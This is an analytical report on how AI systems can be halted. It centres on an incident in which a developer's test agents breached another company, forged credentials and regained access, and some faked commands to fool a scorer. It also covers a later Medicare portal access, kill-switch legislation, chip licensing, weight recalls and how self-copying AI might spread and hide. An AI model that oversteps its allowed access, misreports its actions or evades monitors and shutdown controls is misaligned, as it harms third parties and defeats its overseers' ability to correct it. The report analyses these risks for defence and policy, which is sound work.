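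Besides ending the runs, responders had to clean up what the agents had left behind. In the first hours of 20 July, they removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Such leftovers were dangerous even without the agents that made them. On 19 July, agents in a separate test, running on a different model, found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. Passwords stolen by the Shai-Hulud worm likewise remained usable after npm had removed the infected packages.

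At this point OpenAI still did not know that it had found Hugging Face's attacker. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but as a customer worried about whether its own data was safe. On 20 July it got in touch again because its investigation had found Hugging Face credentials that needed cancelling. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them. The name of one of OpenAI's internal servers had also appeared in Hugging Face's records. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) identifies this exchange as the moment OpenAI learned that its agents were responsible.

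Each company held part of the evidence, and the discovery came three days after their first contact. OpenAI told the public the next day, 21 July. Hugging Face published its detailed timeline on 27 July, while OpenAI at first added only a few points to its earlier statement (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). OpenAI's full report came out a month later.

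OpenAI then shut down the research model more widely, in several steps:

| Date | What OpenAI stopped |
|---|---|
| 19 July | It began ending the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | It blocked all new ExploitGym runs |
| 23 July | Staff reported that all work with the model's family had ended, and locked the weights |
| 25 July | It stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it |
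| 29 July | It found and shut down one more version from the same family |

The version found on 29 July was a checkpoint, a saved stage of a model's training, and was handling little traffic. There is no indication that it did any harm, so stop time, measured to the last harmful action, probably ended around 19 or 20 July. But this copy was on OpenAI's own computers and was still running six days after staff had reported the model family shut down. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates shutdown as relatively straightforward while an AI remains inside data centres. Sending the command may be straightforward, but the developer also needs an accurate list of what is running.

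OpenAI later paused a kind of training for its newest models and moved staff to security and safety work. At the end of August, its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and only some research had resumed. The company describes the cost and delays as significant. Stopping a test on 27 June would have meant a much smaller loss, that of a single evaluation run.

### Whether better monitoring would have been enough

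OpenAI has since extended the software that reads models' reasoning to more of its tests. It estimates that this newer monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the breach began when the agents first got confidential data out of Hugging Face, the alert would have come by 04:38 on 10 July, over nine days before the real one. Suppose staff had then needed the same 5 hours and 34 minutes to begin stopping the runs:

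*24 h − 5 h 34 min = 18 h 26 min*

They would have had at least 18 hours to spare.

The estimate is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about their plans, but an attack is easier to detect after it has been studied. In its review of past activity, OpenAI used lessons from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour. A future group of agents might behave differently or write less about their plans.

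An alert also has to lead to a stop. On 27 June the monitoring worked and staff found the right test run, but they let it continue. If the people on call in July had made the same judgement, an earlier alert would have changed nothing. OpenAI now expects on-call staff to pause a run after a very serious alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

Nobody outside OpenAI has publicly checked its account of the response in detail. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. But their agreement with the company covered only the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists the safeguards, OpenAI's investigation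 and its planned repairs among the subjects they did not assess. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out.

The review does raise a concern about the records an investigator would use. In more than 7% of the transcripts, an agent made it look as if it was running one command while it ran another. The deception was aimed at the test's automatic scorer and seldom at people. The examples the team found were small experiments and easy to spot. Still, an operator who must diagnose a fault quickly needs logs they can trust, and these agents were learning to falsify theirs.

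The main dates have some outside support. Hugging Face worked out the intrusion's timing from its own records and logs it recovered from the agents' base. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained. The account of what OpenAI's staff knew in May and June, and why they kept the tests running, comes almost entirely from the company and is the least certain part. METR has called for independent researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results.

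### The Medicare portal

OpenAI took far longer to tell the Australian government about another of its agents. In June 2026 the agent got into a portal for statistics from Medicare, the country's public health system, and opened both public and non-public files. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said this happened on 18 June. OpenAI told Services Australia, which runs the portal, 84 days later, on 10 September, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026).

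Albanese revealed the breach on 23 September and complained that OpenAI had taken too long to report it (ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026)). By then, the government itself had known about the breach for 13 days. Emails and text messages also suggest delays within the government, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

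The damage seems to have been small. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the files held combined medical statistics and that the agent had not seen any individual's data. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), he calls the impact "relatively minor" but the delay utterly unacceptable. A government taskforce is examining whether the breach broke Australian law and whether the law needs to change.

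The agent may have finished with the portal within minutes, so the 84 days do not measure how long it took to stop the agent. They include both the time OpenAI took to discover the access and the time it then took to tell anyone, and the published dates do not separate the two. A late warning can still prolong the danger, because until an agency knows how an intruder got in, it has no reason to close that route, and another agent could use it. Hugging Face found its intruder without OpenAI's help and could start repairs a week before OpenAI knew what had happened, but a victim that misses an intrusion depends entirely on the developer to report it.

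### Where the time went, compared with older cases

The table compares the Hugging Face incident with four of the earlier failures. For OpenAI, the count starts from the first action in Hugging Face's reconstruction.

| Case | Time to notice | Further time until the stop or correction went out |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare, July 2019 | 3 minutes | 22 minutes |
| Citigroup, May 2022 | About 10 minutes | About 3½ minutes |
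| Google Cloud, June 2025 | 2 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | 3 minutes | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | 10 days 10 hours | 5½ hours |

Engineers at the cloud companies noticed outages almost at once because their own services stopped working. OpenAI's agents harmed somebody else while OpenAI's own products ran normally. In that respect, the agents were more like a worm on a home computer, whose owner may not notice anything wrong.

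OpenAI did have an alarm, despite what the ten days might suggest. Its staff read the alert of 27 June, investigated it and identified the right program, whereas staff at Knight Capital and Citigroup overlooked their warnings. The runs continued for another 22 days after that alert, and for almost all of that time OpenAI could have ended them without any new technology.

OpenAI could also stop with less disruption than Knight could, because Knight's router handled customers' orders and no customer depended on an ExploitGym run. If a company hesitates to pause an internal test after its agents have moved through the network without permission, it will probably hesitate longer to stop a model that brings in revenue. GPT-4o's return and the phase-out of Claude suggest how much pressure there might be to keep such a model running.

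OpenAI might have avoided the argument by deciding before the tests that any unauthorised internet access would end a run, and that the run would stay off until someone had explained the access. On 26 May this rule would have interrupted a few training runs, some perhaps needlessly. Whoever had to approve the restart would also have had to deal with the agents' behaviour, six weeks before other agents reached Hugging Face.

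## Shutdown controls for AI that its developer runs

In July 2026 OpenAI could stop its agents by ending their test runs, cancelling their logins, shutting off the model behind them or closing the data centre. Every developer that hosts its own models has similar options. Staff can order a narrow stop quickly because it interrupts little useful work, but they have to know exactly what to stop. A broad stop requires less knowledge but disrupts more people.

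### Five places to stop a hosted model

| Point of control | What it stops | What can keep running | Weak point in an earlier case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run or session | One agent or one test | Other runs, and anything the agent started elsewhere | When many of OpenAI's agents stopped on 12 July, the rest carried on with the group's notes |
| Account and credentials | Every action that needs those logins | The model, which may find other logins | OpenAI's agents regained access within two days of losing it |
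| Inference service | One model, for all its users | Unlisted copies, and programs the model has already started | OpenAI overlooked one copy until 29 July |
| Data centre | Everything in the building | Copies in other buildings | Facebook's engineers had trouble getting to their own machines |
| Chip | Any program on a chip that loses its permission to run | Chips without the control | Amazon's server leases expired because a database failed |

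Ending a single run saves time mainly because staff can decide faster. Few people depend on one run, so stopping it by mistake does little harm. Staff must still work out which run is causing the harm before they can stop it, and Knight Capital's engineers could not trace the problem in their trading systems to its source.

Cancelling a login is faster than reaching every copy of an agent, because it blocks all the agents that use that login, including those nobody has found. It fails if the agents can get new logins. On 10 July, according to OpenAI, an agent pieced together 14 Hugging Face credentials exposed on the public internet, checked that they worked and shared them with the other agents. Three days later, agents stole the key that one of OpenAI's internal services used to sign its logins, and used it to forge administrator credentials. Until someone replaced the key, the agents could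 make more logins however many staff cancelled.

A developer can cancel only the logins it controls. According to Willison, OpenAI therefore had to ask Hugging Face to cancel the logins that OpenAI's agents had taken from it.

Shutting off the inference service shortens the diagnosis because staff need to identify only the model responsible, not which of its many sessions is at fault. It also stops sessions that nobody has examined. However, a program that an agent has already started on a rented server can keep running because it no longer needs the model.

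Shutting down a data centre requires even less diagnosis, and it would have stopped the copy that OpenAI overlooked. It would also have cut off every other service in the building. Large services often move their work to another site when one fails, so operators would have to turn that feature off or shut down several sites at once.

Staff can start with a narrow stop and broaden it if the harm continues. This works well for a program that doesn't detect the first attempt, but agents that do can find another way in before the broader stop, as OpenAI's did after the repairs of early July. For such agents, staff should end the runs, cut network access and cancel credentials at the same time.

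### Chips that need a licence

A control built into the chip could work even if the owner of the machines refused to cooperate. *Secure, Governable Chips* (Aarne, Fist and Withers, 2024), a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes AI chips that check for a valid licence. A regulator or the manufacturer would issue the licence for a limited period and could refuse to renew it if the owner broke the rules. The chip would then stop working or slow down.

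The licence check would need much stronger protection than existing chips offer, according to the report, because the chip's owner could physically tamper with it. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* rates such built-in controls as low in technological readiness, meaning that they lack even a working prototype. It gives its highest grade to controls that operators apply at the data centre, including switches that turn chips off. Governments that want a stop capability soon will therefore have to rely on the people who run the data centres.

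Licences also expire on a schedule, which limits how fast they can stop anything. If renewal dates are spread evenly and the issuer stops renewing, the average chip keeps running for half the licence period:

*average delay = licence period ÷ 2*

With one-week licences, chips would run for an average of three and a half days after renewals stopped, and the last would stop after a week. Hourly licences would reduce the average to 30 minutes, but a one-hour failure at the licensing service would stop every chip, including those doing legitimate work. Outages can last longer than that, as Amazon's database failure in October 2025 did when it lasted more than two and a half hours.

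The issuer could also send an order to cancel a licence immediately. This would be faster than waiting for the licence to expire, but it would work only on chips that were connected and accepted the order. The expiry date would be a backup for the rest.

### Measures outside the data centre

A hosted model can cause damage on systems that its developer does not control, and it might copy itself to them. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* lists four kinds of emergency measure for a rogue AI system:

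- **Tracing:** investigators find the hardware it is running on, for example through its internet address, and shut that hardware down.
- **Slowing its spread:** cloud providers, financial services and freelance-work sites check customers' identities, so that the system cannot easily rent computers or earn money.
- **Circuit breakers:** operators of power grids, stock markets and supply chains build in safeguards that keep one failure from causing others.
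- **Last resorts:** governments shut down parts of the electrical grid, disable electronics over a wide area with an electromagnetic pulse, or use cyberweapons.

Identity checks and circuit breakers have to be in place before an emergency. They are easier to justify because they would also help against ordinary fraud and accidents. The paper says it is unclear whether the last resorts would work against a system that had spread to personal computers. They would certainly harm people, since hospitals and water systems need the same electricity. While a model remains in its developer's data centres, staff can use far milder measures on it, provided someone decides to do so in time.

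### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

In August 2026 OpenAI adopted a rule that makes stopping the default response to its most severe alerts. Monitoring software reads a model's reasoning and pages researchers and security engineers when the model does something dangerous. They must then pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The full delay between detecting a problem and starting a pause could reach an hour. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the software may take up to 30 minutes after detection to issue the alert. Hugging Face made a similar change after the attack, and its severe alerts now page someone within minutes on any day of the week.

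Hugging Face's records show how much agents can do in that time. Schneier quotes the company's count of about 17,600 actions over the 107.8 hours that it reconstructed:

*17,600 ÷ 107.8 hours × 0.5 hours ≈ 82 actions*

By noze's figure, the agents took 7,677 actions on the busiest day, or about 160 every half hour. If the alert also took its full 30 minutes, they could take about 320 actions before the pause. By comparison, OpenAI took five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs on 19 July, long enough for about 900 actions at the average rate.

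The number of actions is only a rough guide to the harm. Most of the agents' commands probably achieved little, but a single message passed on the 14 working credentials. A half-hour pause for checking is reasonable when harm builds up gradually, but it is too slow if one command can cause most of the damage. A developer could require a person's approval before such commands run.

The rule would probably have changed what happened on 27 June, when staff confirmed that agents were moving through the network but let the test continue. Under the new rule, they could have kept it running only by showing that the alert was false, and the alert was real. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, so the test could still have continued if the software or the staff had rated this one lower.

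OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and tests in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement also covers ordinary use with tools. The software depends on models writing down what they intend to do. Fortune notes that, according to research by Anthropic and others, a model's written reasoning does not always reflect its real aims. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told the magazine that the company had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions in that reasoning.

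OpenAI ultimately aims for fully automatic shutdown for severe problems, with milder responses for lesser ones. Removing the half hour of human checking would make false alarms more frequent. These would do little harm in an internal test, which staff can restart later. But an automatic stop for a public model could cut off millions of people, and users might learn to trigger it on purpose. A developer could avoid much of that risk by letting software end individual sessions and leaving a person to decide whether to shut down the whole model.

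### The order against two Claude models, June 2026

The US government has already forced a company to take hosted models offline. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a Commerce Department order covering its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

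In response, Anthropic disabled both models for all customers, presumably because it had no reliable way to separate US citizens from everyone else. The company said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, that it was already removing access. Its other models stayed available, so customers could switch to those.

Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards, known as a jailbreak. The company reviewed a demonstration in which the model found a few minor software flaws. It said the flaws were already known and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, and the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes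 that the government had not published the order.

The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls*. Anthropic had begun to comply within hours, but getting the order lifted took 18 days. The case suggests that a government can stop a hosted model quickly when the developer cooperates, but it is weaker evidence on whether the government can judge correctly when to do so.

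### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman from California, regards the June order as evidence that the government needs a law for such emergencies. As Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, puts it, officials had to use a blunt trade rule with no option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. On 23 July Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. Congress. Its main provisions are:

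| Subject | Provision |
|---|---|
| AI systems covered | Those developed with computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices |
| Companies covered | Those that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year |
| Required controls | Stop inference; end user access; suspend an account, user or pattern of use; shut the system down |
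| Reporting | Within 15 days of learning of a covered incident |
| Who can order a stop | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the head of national intelligence |
| Appeals | To the same secretary within 48 hours, with an answer due in five days; to a federal appeals court within 60 days |
| Penalties | Up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions |

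The secretary could issue an order after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds. In the first, an AI system interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down. In the second, it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system. In the third, it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage. The fourth is a loss of control, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Officials could therefore act before anyone died, but only after one of these incidents.

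The department would have 90 days to write rules on the required controls. It would have to consider a graduated set of responses, in which a company might first slow the system down, restrict its users or turn off one capability, then suspend it and finally shut it down. Another response would be to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version of the system. The department would also have to consider the risk that stopping a system could disrupt critical infrastructure.

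The law requires the department to consider graduated responses when it writes the rules, but not to adopt them. Lieu describes it more strongly, as restricting a system first and shutting it down only when nothing less will do. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so officials could begin with a full shutdown if they judged the danger serious enough. This could help against agents that exploit the time between one response and the next.

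### No deadline for the stop

The bill sets deadlines for reports, rules and appeals, but none for stopping the model. After an order, a company would have to save the model's weights and activity records, notify users and operators where possible, and confirm that it had carried out the order, all "as soon as practicable." Without a time limit, a company that took five hours to stop its model could claim to have complied, just like one that took five minutes. Congress could require each company to measure its stop time in drills and meet a limit that the department sets.

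Another clause weakens the duty. Under the bill, a violation caused by a technical defect does not count if the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. This protects companies from fines over minor faults. Read literally, it could also excuse a kill switch that failed during an emergency, as long as the company repaired it in that time. An exception for emergency orders would prevent this.

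The penalties would weigh most on smaller companies. A firm that earned $500 million a year from a model would take in about $1.4 million a day, so a $20 million daily fine would be about 15 times its revenue from that model. The fine and the revenue are equal at:

*$20 million × 365 = $7.3 billion a year*

A company that earned more than this from one model would lose more money each day by obeying the order than by ignoring it and paying the fine, so the fine alone might not be enough to make it comply. Officials could impose the fine only after giving the company notice and a chance for a hearing. The government could still ask a court to enforce the order, and few large companies would want to defy a court in public.

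Preserving the weights lets investigators study what went wrong, but it also leaves a complete copy of a dangerous model on the company's computers. Someone has to secure that copy, as OpenAI did with its research model in July. The bill would require officials to check compliance through audits, inspections or activity records. This requirement is one of the bill's strongest parts, because a company may report in good faith that it has stopped a model when it has overlooked a copy.

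### Testing the bill against the two incidents

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), a press release from the Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, states that the bill addresses the problems behind both the Hugging Face attack and the June order. The bill's text does not fit either case well. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, eight days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible for the attack, so the drafters could hardly have had that incident in mind.

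The bill may not cover the Hugging Face attack, because the attack began in a test and the bill covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses, and the bill specifies that it takes place in a controlled environment. The government could argue that the exclusion no longer applied once the agents had left that environment. OpenAI could answer that ExploitGym was still structured testing, which the bill does not define.

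The bill also applies only to AI that a company offers to others, which excludes the unreleased research model behind most of the agents. The other agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. According to OpenAI, these agents repeated one of the attacks and copied private test data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. Even on the broadest reading of the testing clause, officials might have had the power to stop the public model but not the research model that led the attack. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) also compares the bill's two limits with the facts of the breach.

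An order would have come too late in any case. Officials would not have known which company to send it to until 20 July, when OpenAI connected its agents to the attack, and by then OpenAI had already begun stopping the runs. A report of the first warnings in late May could have helped more, since the 15-day deadline would have fallen in mid-June, weeks before the attack. But those warnings also concerned unreleased models. The audit might have found the overlooked copy before 29 July.

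In the June case, the jailbreak had caused no known harm and the model had not resisted a shutdown, so it is hard to see which kind of covered incident had taken place. The revenue test might also have excluded Fable 5, because a newly launched model earned nothing in the previous calendar year, unless regulators count its predecessors' earnings. The department could change the definitions of covered companies and systems by rule, which might solve the revenue problem but would not make a jailbreak a covered incident.

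Congress could fix the larger gap by covering every model a company runs that is above the cost threshold, including those it uses only internally. The testing exclusion could end as soon as a model affects a system outside the test. Developers could still provoke dangerous behaviour in a sealed environment, which they need to do to study it.

### Progress in Congress

In late November 2026, the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends, according to Broadband Breakfast. House Democrats elected him caucus chair, their fourth-highest position, on 18 November, so if the bill does not pass this session, he will have more influence over the agenda from January.

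A separate Senate bill, the AI Emergency Button Act, would require a kill switch in every advanced model sold in the United States but let the developer decide when to use it. On 16 September its backer John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance it by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul of Kentucky objected and proposed a committee to study the risks first, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay (The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026)).

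### The British amendment and the EU's stop button

A proposed amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would give the government power over buildings as well as AI models. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, drafted it with ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter AI regulation. More than ten MPs from several parties supported it, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*.

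Alex Sobel's amendment would allow regulations that give a minister "last-resort powers" in an AI security or operational emergency (ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*). The minister could then direct the shutdown of a data centre or the AI systems in it. Computer Weekly describes the intended trigger as a catastrophic risk to people's lives, essential services or national security. The government would have to write the regulations before a minister had these powers. By 21 August the wider bill was in the House of Lords, where members were proposing their own changes (UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026)).

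The British power would apply to a place, so it avoids some of the American bill's gaps. A minister could stop a secret research model or a test as easily as a commercial product, as long as it ran in Britain. Officials would not have to identify the responsible program before acting. But closing a data centre could cut off hospitals, banks and other customers with no connection to the emergency, so the proposal's other option, stopping only the AI systems inside, is more useful. The power would not cover a model that served British users from a data centre abroad.

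Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as software for screening job applicants, so that a human overseer can interrupt them and bring them to a safe state. The overseer usually works for the organisation that uses the system. An employer could stop its screening software if it began rejecting qualified people, but the underlying model would keep running for its other users.

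This arrangement speeds up the decision, because someone close to the harm can act without asking the developer or a minister. It does not help with an attack that involves many customers at once. The article also sets no time limit for the stop. The Act largely exempts research and testing before a system goes on the market, so the article would not have required a stop button for OpenAI's unreleased model.

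### Objections to giving anyone a switch

Anthropic's experience in June is a good argument against shutting down models on thin evidence. The company warned that if a single narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new model, because no known safeguard stops every jailbreak. It still supports letting the government block unsafe models through a transparent, fair legal process based on technical facts.

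The AI Kill Switch Act would provide some of that process. It defines the incidents that justify an order and would require officials to report their reasons to Congress. But it doesn't require them to show the company their evidence before a shutdown. The company's first appeal would go to the official who gave the order, silence would count as a refusal, and the model would stay off in the meantime. Having a judge review emergency orders within a day or two would catch mistakes sooner without delaying the shutdown.

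A government might also use a shutdown power to punish a company. This is a realistic worry, since US agencies had to stop using Claude after Anthropic's dispute with the government over military uses. Kennedy's approach would avoid the problem by leaving the choice to the developer. But on 27 June OpenAI's staff had the evidence and the ability to stop a dangerous run, and let it continue. A government power is worth having for such cases, if Congress limits the grounds for using it and courts can reverse an order quickly.

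Lieu and Moran's supporters cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters favoured requiring companies to keep a way to shut down their models. As described, the poll covered only whether companies should have this ability, and did not measure how many of those voters would also trust officials to order a shutdown.

An attacker who gained control of a kill switch could turn off a service that millions of people use. Neither the House bill nor Kennedy's would give the government its own switch. Under the House bill, officials would order a shutdown and the company's staff would carry it out through their own controls, so no single switch would stop every model. Chip licences would be riskier, because an intruder at the issuer could disable many companies' chips.

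A model might try to disable its off switch. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* notes that models have already tried to do this, as well as to copy themselves and hide their motives. A developer can make this harder by keeping the shutdown controls on a separate network, with logins that no agent can reach. The need for this precaution is real, since OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's own monitoring tool on 19 July. When developers test whether agents can break out, they should include the shutdown controls among the targets.

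Senator Paul, whose objection concerns the people who depend on AI, asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. The House bill's cost and revenue thresholds would exempt most makers of such software, but a hospital tool built on a covered model would still stop when that model did. The bill asks officials only to consider requiring a backup. They could require developers to keep an earlier model ready for medical and other essential services, and to practise switching to it.

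## Stopping AI copies on other people's computers

OpenAI's 30-minute rule and the AI Kill Switch Act rely on controls that a developer applies to its own service. Those controls can't stop a model whose weights people have already downloaded, or an AI system that copies itself onto other people's computers. Developers have tried several times to withdraw downloaded weights. For AI that spreads by itself, the best evidence comes from worms, botnets, laboratory tests and a simulated crisis.

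### Attempts to withdraw published weights

In early 2023 Meta shared its language model LLaMA only with researchers it had approved. Someone then posted a torrent of the model on the message board 4chan. People who download a torrent share pieces of the file with one another, so there is no central server to shut down. According to Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, LLaMA was the first private AI model from a major technology firm to leak to the public. 4chan users soon claimed to be running it on their own computers.

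Meta tried to contain the leak with copyright law. Its *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) asked the code-hosting site GitHub to remove a project called llama-dl and stated that most of the projects copied from it also broke the law. GitHub applied the request to all 403 projects in the family. That single request cleared them from GitHub but had no effect on the torrent or on files people had already saved.

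Microsoft acted much faster in 2024. Its researchers released a model, WizardLM-2, and deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded their own copies, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*. After the withdrawal, OctoAI, a company that ran AI models for customers, still offered it under the name "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned", which a search for WizardLM-2 could easily miss. Featherless AI's *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024) lists a version from 23 May that another developer had altered to make it refuse fewer requests.

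A newer case is Mage-Flow, an image generator that Microsoft removed from Hugging Face in or after late July 2026. M-vdBerg, a user who had saved the files, uploaded an identical copy and offers in *Mage-Flow* to delete it if a rights holder asks. But Microsoft had released the model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone share it, so the company has a weaker legal case than Meta had. Mage-Flow needs only 18 to 20 gigabytes of memory, so it can run on a single high-end graphics card. Hugging Face does not track downloads of the new copy, so its page can't be used to estimate how many others exist.

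Hosting sites can also remove models that other people have modified. In early October 2026, Hugging Face took down a modified version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 that its creator had advertised for cyberattacks. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) found that the same creator still offered another version without safeguards. In July, the site had hosted more than 6,500 models labeled as having had their safety features removed.

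In all these cases, the recall made the model harder to find but did not stop copies that people already had. WannaCry was easier to stop because each new copy contacted a web address before doing anything else, whereas downloaded weights can run without contacting anyone. A recall still has some value, because fewer people will come across a dangerous model by chance, and not everyone who wants one has the skill to strip out a model's safeguards.

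A recall might work better for the largest models, because few people have the hardware to run them. A developer could ask the companies that host such a model to switch it off, but all of them would have to agree.

### How far downloadable models trail hosted ones

The best downloadable models are now a few months behind the best hosted ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long downloadable models took to match earlier top scores. On 3 December, the closest was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, which was 93 days behind, while Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated an average gap of four months for 2026.

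The gap in hacking ability is somewhat wider. Barry put it at six to seven months in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*, based on GLM-5.3, then the strongest downloadable model on Epoch's cyber index. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the gap at four to seven months in July, down from six to ten for most of 2025. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that this estimate has broadly held. The two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one.

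In June 2026, Anthropic took Claude Mythos 5 and one other model offline on the US government's order. In November, within five months of the shutdown, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has similar hacking ability. People with enough hardware could then download that model, and an order to a single company could no longer stop it. Shutting down a hosted model may therefore delay the spread of a dangerous ability by only a few months. Defenders can use that time to fix the weaknesses it could exploit.

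### How AI copies differ from worms

An AI system that spread without permission would resemble a worm, but it would need far more from each machine it took over. The table compares worms and botnets with a copy of a large model.

| Feature | Worms and botnets | Copy of a large AI model |
|---|---|---|
| File size | Slammer: 404 bytes | Kimi K3: about 1.4 terabytes if compressed |
| Hardware | Almost any vulnerable computer | Many AI chips linked together |
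| Running cost | Very little, and the victim pays | Electricity and costly chips for as long as it runs |
| Visibility to cloud companies | Low for infections in homes and offices | Potentially high, because it occupies chips they rent out |
| Changing methods | Mostly when the operators send new code | Could find a new route by itself |

Kimi K3, the predecessor of Kimi K3.1 Pro, has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*). If each parameter takes half a byte, a common degree of compression, the file is about 3.5 billion times as large as Slammer. A connection of one gigabit a second, fast for a home, would need about three hours to send it:

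*1.4 terabytes × 8 bits per byte ÷ 1 gigabit per second ≈ 11,200 seconds*

If every copy sent itself to one new machine at a time and always found a suitable one, there would be 128 copies after a day. Slammer reached that number in about a minute. Faster connections inside data centres would shorten the transfer, but the copies would still have to find suitable machines. A single copy would need at least 18 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each just to store its weights.

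Smaller models avoid most of these limits. One with 4 billion parameters at two bytes each is 8 gigabytes, which the same connection could send in about a minute. Such models are generally less capable, so a system that spread this way would trade some ability for speed. That tradeoff will shrink if developers learn to fit more ability into small files.

An agent can also spread without copying its model's weights. The program that carries out its actions is small and can send requests to a model running elsewhere. If a developer such as OpenAI runs that model, the developer can cut the agent off. But if the agent can switch to a downloadable model on another machine, it no longer depends on the developer.

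### Whether scattered copies could hide

AI copies need chips to run, which gives defenders places to look for them. Most powerful AI chips are in data centres, whose owners know which customer is using each machine and how much electricity it draws. These chips are in short supply. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). An AI copy that took over chips at a busy company would slow down the service for paying customers, who would complain. If governments tracked where new chips went, the copies would also find it harder to replace ageing hardware.

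*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, says that a rogue AI might have to find computing power on many unrelated devices and overcome their defences, while its opponents could use whole data centres.

But cloud companies may fail to notice misuse even when they have the data to detect it. During the July attack, Hugging Face had to ask Modal to remove OpenAI's agents from a customer's workspace. Criminals already steal computing power from other people's machines to mine cryptocurrency. An AI copy that paid its bills would be even harder to distinguish from an ordinary customer.

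METR described the danger of dispersed AI copies in a November 2024 threat model. Vermeer cites it among the scenarios in which an AI copies itself across the world's computers and coordinates the copies over the internet. Later tests have made such copying more plausible. Landymore reports in *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine* that AI models copied themselves onto other machines without human help in a study by the research group Palisade. A successful test does not show that a copy could find enough chips to keep running outside the laboratory.

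The history of botnets suggests that scattered AI copies would be hard to eliminate. Suppose investigators stopped 99% of 500 copies. If the remaining five doubled every three hours, as in the earlier example, there would be 1,280 a day later. Investigators would also need permission to act in each country. Only ten of the 34 countries that asked for data on PlugX infections removed the malware.

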